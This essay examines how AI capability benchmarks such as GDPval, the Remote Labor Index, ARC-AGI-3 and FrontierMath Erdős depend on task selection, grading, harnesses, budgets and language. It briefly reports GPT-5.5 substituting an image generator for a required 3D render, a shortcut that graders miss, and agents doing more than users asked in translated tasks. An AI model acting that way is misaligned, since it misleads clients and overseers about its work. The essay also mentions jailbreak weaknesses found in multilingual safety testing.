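The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the job categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those their method could not handle. These included tutoring, which requires talking with a client, local photography, and back-end programming, which graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. They then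 bought samples of past work, for $41 each on average, and kept 240 projects. Many involve 3D models, architecture, video, audio or graphic design.

An AI agent got the freelancer's brief and input files, and a list of the file formats the graders could open. Three people independently compared the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

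| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Median working time for a human | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's version or calls it a tie | The AI's version meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
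| Best score at release | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in later results | Roughly 74% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The later RLI score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the results came out in July 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5 a slightly higher figure, 16.1%.

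Both the models and changes in the test setup contributed to the rise from 2.5%. The original tests had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the index, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts.

Results also depended heavily on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched that of human graders, about 3%. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its own 3D model but used an image generator instead. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems still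 have difficulty operating that kind of software.

Human graders also disagree. Two experts marking the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time, so any single verdict is uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement for RLI, but two graders who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

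### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in RLI. The two tests used some of the same models, so the gap doesn't come from comparing old systems with new ones.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models produce fairly well. RLI includes much more design, audio and video. Its graders described animations that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. The agents matched the freelancers on some audio editing, logos, report writing and interactive charts, and some of these tasks are a lot like GDPval's. RLI also excluded back-end programming,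 which AI models tend to be good at, and this may have lowered the scores too.

Mazeika and colleagues add that GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web searches, while RLI tests whole commissions. They think good results on GDPval show that AI can help workers, not that it can replace them. They have an interest in promoting RLI, which is their own index, and OpenAI's researchers would reply that every GDPval task comes from a real work product. But a legal memo or a sales forecast is usually one step in somebody's job, while a finished animation is what the client paid for. RLI's projects are longer, but this explains less of the difference in results than one might expect, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI didn't fall as the human working time rose.

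The percentages also measure different things. On GDPval, a second, equally skilled expert would win about half of the comparisons, so 47.6% is close to parity. On RLI, a second competent freelancer should satisfy the client most of the time, so parity would be far above 50%. Neither team reports how a second professional would score, but the real gap between the two tests is probably wider than the difference between the percentages.

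At the end of 2025, a company could have cited GDPval to say that AI was close to Competent (the median skilled adult's level) at professional work, and a critic could have cited RLI to say that it was far below that level. Both would have been quoting a careful study accurately, because the two studies cover different task families that both count as "professional work".

### From many domains to one level

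Researchers who test a model in several domains need a rule for combining the results into one level. For example, on a test with ten domains and a threshold of 60, a model might score 80 in nine domains and 20 in the tenth, spatial reasoning.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (9 × 80 + 20) ÷ 10 | 74 |
| Share of domains passed | 9 of the 10 domains reach 60 | 90% |
| Weakest domain | The lowest of the ten scores | 20 |

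The system's mean score is well above the threshold, but its score in its weakest domain is far below it. Whether a 90% share is enough depends on what "most" means, which Morris and colleagues did not define.

The mean makes sense for a customer who uses all ten domains about equally and can tolerate a bad result in one. But it gives a developer little reason to fix the weak domain, because raising spatial reasoning from 20 to 60 adds 4 points to the mean, while raising the other nine from 80 to 90 adds 9. A developer who cares about the share of domains passed has a reason to raise spatial reasoning to the pass mark of 60, but gains nothing from reaching only 59 and loses nothing if the other nine fall from 80 to 60.

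A customer who can't predict which domain they will need should look at the weakest one. But the lowest of many measured scores tends to be below the true score for that domain. If a system's true score is 80 in all ten domains and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest measured score will be about 72 on average. This gap grows with the number of domains.

All three results depend on how the researchers divide tasks into domains, even when the system stays the same. If they split spatial reasoning into maps, shapes and diagrams, and the system scores 20 in each, there are twelve domains, the mean is 65 and the share passed is 75%. If they instead combine spatial reasoning with arithmetic into one domain called "problem solving", that domain scores 50, the mean rises to about 77 and the lowest domain score rises from 20 to 50. How much each domain should count is a version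 of the weighting problem in the billing example.

A weak domain lowers the geometric and harmonic means more than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 69.6 in the example. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, is 61.5. With a bar of 70, the system would pass on the arithmetic mean but narrowly fail on the geometric mean.

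### What the Joint Research Centre found

The European Union needs a rule for deciding which AI models are "general-purpose", because its AI Act puts legal duties on their providers. To qualify, a model must be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide which models do and tries out different rules. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it is not the Commission's position.

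The evaluation covers four cognitive abilities chosen from a list of 14: searching for relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The paper acknowledges that a different selection might be defensible. The evaluation doesn't average raw benchmark scores, because 80% on an easy benchmark and 80% on a hard one are different achievements. Instead, it uses over 16,000 questions, each rated for how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it answers half of the questions correctly.

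They applied this to 15 models, ranging from very early GPT models to OpenAI's o1, and varied three choices.

The type of mean hardly mattered. GPT-4o scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the gaps were similar for most of the other models. Burden and colleagues tried thresholds at every quarter point from 1 to 5, and each of the 15 models fell on the same side of every threshold under all three means. They recommend the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

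The threshold mattered much more. These counts use the arithmetic means in the study:

| Threshold | Models that qualify, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

Burden and colleagues consider 4.0 a good threshold because it seems to capture the models that people intuitively see as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their table GPT-4o scores 3.90, just below the threshold, while a small model from the DeepSeek family, with about 14 billion parameters, scores 4.13. Few people would call that model general-purpose but not GPT-4o, so either the threshold or the choice of domains needs reconsidering.

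The number of domains that a model must pass also changed which models qualified. If a model has to pass all of them, the list of qualifying models shrinks quickly as the threshold rises. Many models have similar scores, so requiring one domain more or fewer can change whether several of them qualify. Burden and colleagues suggest three domains out of four as one possible rule, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot.

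Their finding about the means may not hold more widely. The three means agree because the models were about equally good in all the domains, unlike the system in the invented example. The domains are all things that language models do with text, and the researchers left out visual processing and planning, among others. The failures on RLI suggest that a profile with those abilities would be much less even, in which case the choice of mean could matter a great deal.

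### When the claimant picks the tasks

A developer can make each of these choices in good faith, but can also make them to get a particular result. In the ten-domain example, a developer who leaves out spatial reasoning gets a mean of 80, a pass in every remaining domain and a weakest score of 80. No rule for combining domains protects against this.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition of AGI such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people and which tasks, the questions Morris and colleagues raised, or the conditions of access and effort. These details largely determine whether a system counts as AGI, so whoever sets them also decides when AGI can be said to have arrived. That decision can move company valuations and trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones compares a company's own criterion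 to a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it, but doesn't conclude that the criterion must be wrong.

Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper has one author, who chose the definitions and scored them alone, so another scorer might get somewhat different results. Still, it seems right that the same system can pass one definition and fail another, and GDPval and RLI show the same thing with tasks.

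A developer could influence a result through its choice of tasks. OpenAI sells models and also wrote GDPval, but a model from its rival Anthropic came first, which suggests that the tasks weren't chosen to make OpenAI's models win. Selection can still favour AI in general. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people, all of which probably make work harder for any model. The paper discloses these exclusions, but a newspaper headline about AI matching experts is unlikely to mention them.

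The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI keep 230 of RLI's 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether those projects are a fair sample of freelance work. Anyone can read GDPval's 220 public tasks, although developers can also train models on them. Other companies can run the tasks on new models, as Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, has done with GPT-6 Astra.

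It also helps if someone other than the claimant writes the tasks, though the claimant still has some choices. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI.

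The claimant also chooses which tests to talk about. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Astra scored much lower on professional tasks from outside OpenAI. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, it passed 42.6%, slightly behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 45.9%. That is a strong result on a hard test, and leading with the best numbers is not dishonest. But a reader who saw only the announcement might think there was little Astra would fail.

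Hidden and independently written tasks make a score more trustworthy, but they don't show whether it is the right score for the claim. To judge that, a reader has to compare the tasks, including those the researchers left out, with the wording of the claim. This is much easier if the claimant named the task family before seeing the results.

### The evaluation gap

Even a fair selection of tasks may be a poor guide to what happens when people use the system. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

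In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid work, GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

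OpenAI tested GPT-5 on GDPval requests shortened to 42% of their original length on average. The shortened requests left out hints such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Managers often write short requests too, but their employees can ask what they meant.

They also calculated how much time GPT-5 might save an expert. On average, a GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes and GPT-5 about four and a half, so the model is roughly 90 times as fast. But somebody has to check the result, which takes 109 minutes on average, and do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. With M for the model's time, R for the review, H for the human's time and w for the model's win rate, the expected time is

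M + R + (1 − w) × H

With GPT-5, which has a win rate of 39%, the task takes about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model. This rough estimate may understate the speedup, since an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good. However, the calculation leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes, and the experts rated about 3% of those losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

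By the same formula, a model has to win about 28% of the time before it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the expert slower, even though it produced drafts 327 times as fast as a professional.

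## Tools, supporting software and budgets

The Center for AI Safety changed the test setup as well as the models when it retested AI agents on freelance projects, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the models alone. The same problem affects most published results, because a language model can only take in text or images and produce text. It depends on the harness, the software around it, to open a file, run a program or look up what happened an hour ago. A score therefore always describes a model, a harness and a budget together.

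### What a harness does

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) are a good illustration because the official harness is simple. The games are turn-based puzzles, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. On each turn, the harness does roughly the following:

1. It puts together the input for the model. This includes general instructions, which are the same for every model, a text version of the screen, the current level and a record of earlier moves.
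2. It sends the input to the model, with settings such as how much the model should reason before it replies.
3. It looks for a move in the reply. ARC Prize's harness accepts either ordinary text with the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. One of the actions also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63.
4. It makes the move in the game and collects the new screen.
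5. It keeps some of what happened for the next turn and drops the rest.

The harness repeats this until the game ends or the run reaches its limit. For office work or programming, a harness may also run the model's code, search the web, retry after an error or use another model to check a draft. ARC Prize leaves such tools off by default and declares any exceptions.

Any of these steps can change the score. For example, if the harness can't find a move in the model's reply, the reasoning on that turn is wasted. On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends heavily on what the harness keeps between turns.

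### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

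OpenAI then ran the same model on the same public games with retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction, which summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The comparison is fairly clean, but OpenAI changed both settings together and didn't report separate scores, so we can't tell which helped more. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests.

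According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But there was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features of Anthropic's interface. If so, using the same interface for every model could have disadvantaged some more than others.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

For the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested the model in two harnesses and published both results. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are again retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort (costs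 here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

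The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of reasoning effort. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Small differences between effort levels mean little, since ARC Prize bases each result on a single run. The 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, all of which scored about the same.

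The costs are also well above the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows. In September, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carried a note that it showed only systems below that amount. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and the post about them doesn't mention the limit, so a reader who relied on the policy would underestimate the budget for these scores.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. It now reports results from both the Standard harness and the adapter, which shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

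On the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose about eightfold in two months, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. But many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, making the increase look almost thirteenfold. TNW admits making this mistake. Claude Opus 5, which led in July, scored 30.16%, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test it at only one level of reasoning.

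OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This is accurate for the adapter, but on the Standard harness Astra was more than 37 points short of a perfect score. The announcement also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who calls Astra the best model his organisation has tested. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", which OpenAI had not claimed.

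ARC Prize also declined to make that claim. It called Astra's results a major milestone but said it had never meant a perfect score to count as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't think they represent the complexity of the real world.

Other models have since caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize's policy is to report the two harnesses separately. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the adapter, while the 30.16% still listed for Opus 5 dates from before ARC Prize published any adapter scores. Comparing those two rows repeats the mistake in the September headlines.

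### How much the harness usually matters

Other tests show both large and small effects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a Robocurve experiment in which an Astra model had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. In one condition, the model used the original controls. In the other, it had tools for adjusting the speed of the arms and for sending several commands in one reply. Both conditions had the same limit on calls to the model.

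| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of AI processing per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Each condition had just ten attempts, but if the controls made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A buyer who had tried the original controls would have concluded that the model was too slow and unreliable for the job.

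In mathematics, a model has sometimes had the same total score in two harnesses while solving partly different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard problems in the ordinary web app, with web search and code execution, and also 6 of 48 in Epoch's own harness. It solved only four of the problems in both, so it solved eight in all. Running it only in the web app would have missed two of them.

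The harness probably matters most when it lacks something the model needs. Sol lost its earlier reasoning between moves, and the robot had to wait for a new reply before each command. A model working on a self-contained maths problem may have what it needs in a basic setup, so extra features add little.

### What $300 buys

Limits on money and time can change a result even if the model and harness stay the same. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces Epoch AI's benchmark of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these questions, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

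Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours of work. Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any conjectures. It disproved one in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247, for a score of 2 out of 68, or 3%.

Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's budget was actually more than $300. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices yet, so the harness calculated its costs from GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Each failed attempt cost between $545 and $572. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". That cost $405, so they left it out of the score.

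Because the attempts went past the intended limit, it is possible to estimate what Astra would have scored under other limits:

| Limit per conjecture | Solved in this run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | 0% |
| $300 | 2 | 3% |
| $500 | 3 | 4% |

With a $200 limit, Astra would have tied with the four models that solved nothing. These estimates are rough because Astra paced itself using an incorrect figure for its remaining budget. The cost of a solution also depends on luck. Astra disproved the first of these conjectures in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271.

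Results also depend on whether the budget limits dollars or computation. When the harness charged Astra at Sol's prices, it in effect gave the two models roughly the same amount of text to work with, and Astra solved three conjectures. At its own higher prices, Astra solved only two for $300. A university with a fixed grant would want the figure at Astra's own prices, while a researcher comparing the two models' abilities might prefer the figure at Sol's.

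Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with the roughly $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom estimate from the benchmark score. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. It completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 172 attempts in total.

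Some of the conjectures don't need large budgets, and larger budgets have not yet helped on most of them. But 5 out of 68 is a different kind of result from 2 out of 68. Epoch AI warns that 5 out of 68 isn't a benchmark score, because the budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied. The claim "Astra can solve 7% of these problems" is true only if it allows repeated attempts and six-figure spending.

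Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, gives an even higher count, listing 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch lists its official runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately. Without this separation, a count of successes is "a numerator without a denominator", as Adamczewski and Bloom put it, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or what they cost.

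Meeting the success criterion, a proof in Lean, also uses part of the budget. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a result that mathematicians could cite. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it couldn't translate into Lean for $300. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

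### Whose capability is it?

ARC Prize originally allowed only the model's own performance on its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, the reason was that the benchmark should measure the AI's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into software for a particular task. Tests with Duke University support this. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% therefore depended on the programmers' work and should not be credited to the model alone.

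OpenAI replies that nobody ever tests a model in isolation. The official harness also involves choices, and in July it discarded reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep. Human players remember why they made their last move, so a test that removes that memory from a model isn't obviously a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize can answer that the model can write good notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording objects, coordinates and plans, and scored 62.7% using these notes. A model that does much worse when it has to rely on its notes has a real weakness, even if most customers will never see it.

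According to the company blog Noqta, ARC Prize Foundation co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings available to every user. This seems right because it separates help that works only on known tasks from help that works on new ones. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about any particular game, and Astra did well with them on games that the public can't see.

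The settings can't explain the whole result either. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the non-public set at every reasoning level. ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets to agree within 15 points, so most of the gap must come from the model.

Results are harder to attribute when a model builds its own tools. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is a good reason not to compare the scores with human ones, but the model wrote the tools itself, so they are much better evidence of its own ability than a hand-built harness would be.

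A claim about the model and harness together, such as "Astra with retained reasoning and compaction", avoids most of this dispute. To make a claim about the model itself, a developer can test it with several general-purpose harnesses and report the range. At maximum reasoning, Astra's range on ARC-AGI-3 is 62.7% to 98.6%. The lower figure is safer for someone who doesn't know which harness they will have.

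### The best harness or an ordinary one

The "potential, not deployment" principle of Morris and colleagues supports using the best available harness. A poor harness can hide an ability, as Sol's results show. This matters a great deal for safety because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the harness that works best.

But the best case can be of little use to a customer. Epoch has used a measure it jokingly calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink", which counts a problem as solved if any run of any model in any harness has solved it. This helps to estimate which problems are within reach of current AI, but a customer would have to pay for all of those runs to get the same results. A company choosing a model needs to know how well it performs in the software the company will use, within the company's budget.

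It isn't always obvious which harness reflects ordinary use. ARC Prize's Standard harness is standard only in that every model gets it. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the adapter is closer to what users of those products normally get. A programmer who connects a model to a company's own software through OpenAI's older interface may get results closer to Standard's.

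The choice of harness should depend on the claim. Using the same harness for each model is a reasonable rule for comparisons, provided it doesn't favour one provider's features. A claim made to customers should be based on the harness they will get. A claim that something is possible can be based on the best harness, as long as it states the cost and the number of attempts.

A claim that a model can't do something should be based on tests with the best available harness and should be dated, because someone may build a better harness later. Within three weeks of releasing Sol, OpenAI roughly tripled its score on the public games without changing the model.

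## Languages and input conditions

A company controls the harness its customers get but not how they write. One customer writes in Telugu, and another leaves out half the facts and supplies them later. Most benchmarks use complete requests in English. In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave models the same tasks in other languages or in less convenient forms, and the scores nearly always fell.

### Agents in other languages

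An agent's task is harder to translate than a quiz question because the request, tools, database and marking software must all stay consistent. If the request gives a product's Thai name and the shop's database lists only the English one, the agent may never find it. In *BabelArena*, a study from Alibaba, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 40 tasks translated into Chinese. When a model translated each piece of text separately, names or references no longer matched in 20% of the tasks. A shared list of translations, checks by three AI models and human review reduced this to 2.5%.

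*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) used a similar list to translate GAIA2, an existing test for agents, into ten languages, including Spanish, Turkish, Hindi and Japanese. In GAIA2, the agent operates an invented person's phone, with apps such as email and a calendar, and software compares its actions with the required ones. The open-weight model Gemma 4 translated the tasks and the phones' contents. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

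| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English, and the losses were concentrated in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. The choice of agent could still matter more than the language, since Opus 4.7's average score in the other languages was higher than any other agent's score in English.

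The gap depends on the number of attempts and how many must succeed. For Opus, it was 14.0 points on a single attempt, 9.1 when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. Opus could often find the solution in another language, but did so less consistently. Anthropic could accurately cite any of the three figures.

To estimate how much of the gap comes from the test itself, the researchers had AI agents diagnose Opus's failures, comparing them with successful English runs of the same tasks where available. They attribute 55% of the gap to Opus, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the marking software. On single attempts, Opus would therefore account for roughly 8 of the 14 points. Five people reviewed 140 of the diagnoses and agreed with 128.

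Even a correct translation can make a task harder. Japanese, Mandarin and Indonesian often leave out the articles and plural endings that English requires, so a request about "the meeting" may not show whether the person means one meeting or several. Linguists who examined the runs blamed such missing cues for the most consequential cases of agents doing more than the user asked. A native speaker might have added a word to make the number clear, so real users could get better results than the translated requests suggest.

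### Languages with less training data

Kuang and colleagues included more low-resource languages, those for which developers have little training text. Their test has 699 tasks, such as ordering food, planning trips and handling customer service, in 23 languages. The low-resource languages are Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu.

On single attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in the high-resource language group, which includes English, Chinese and Arabic, 48.1% in the medium group and 44.8% in the low group. The five models in the study, which also included GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in the low group than in the high group. Weaker translations may explain some of this gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, translations averaged 4.28 in the high group and 3.91 in the low group. Human experts graded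 only the high group's translations, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the others.

An agent can also finish the task but reply in the wrong language. Kuang and colleagues scored language separately from task completion, and a single passage in another language was enough to fail. When planning trips and shopping, Opus 4.8 kept to the user's language in 61.8% of runs. Agents often opened with a line of English before giving the plan in the right language. A supplier of a billing assistant would therefore have to decide, when setting its success criterion, whether an Urdu answer with an English opening counts as correct.

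The language of tool descriptions can also affect an agent's performance. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, first described every tool to the model in English, then switched three tools to Thai, three more to Vietnamese, and so on through Indonesian and Chinese. The mean success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.55, and most of the loss came with the first added language. A company that buys software tools from suppliers in several countries might see some of this loss even if all of its customers write in English.

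Developers often don't say which languages their claims cover. Caciolai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes no multilingual results.

### What the safety institutes found

Governments have compared languages too, mainly to see whether safeguards hold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). In their first joint exercise, in late 2024, the members tested Llama 3.1 on a benchmark in 14 languages. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they wanted to learn how to test together and didn't expect new results.

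*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. People and translation software translated over 6,000 prompts, native speakers checked them, and human annotators judged the replies. Safeguard results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, English was about 8% behind the best-performing language for one model and 14% behind for the other.

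These institutes also found that translation can invalidate a test. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators for Cantonese judged the replies under the law of Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

The third joint exercise tested agents, and the European Commission announced its results in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates across nine languages of about 33–57% for one model and 14–35% for the other. The first model did best in English, but the second did not. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and chance could explain many of the differences between languages.

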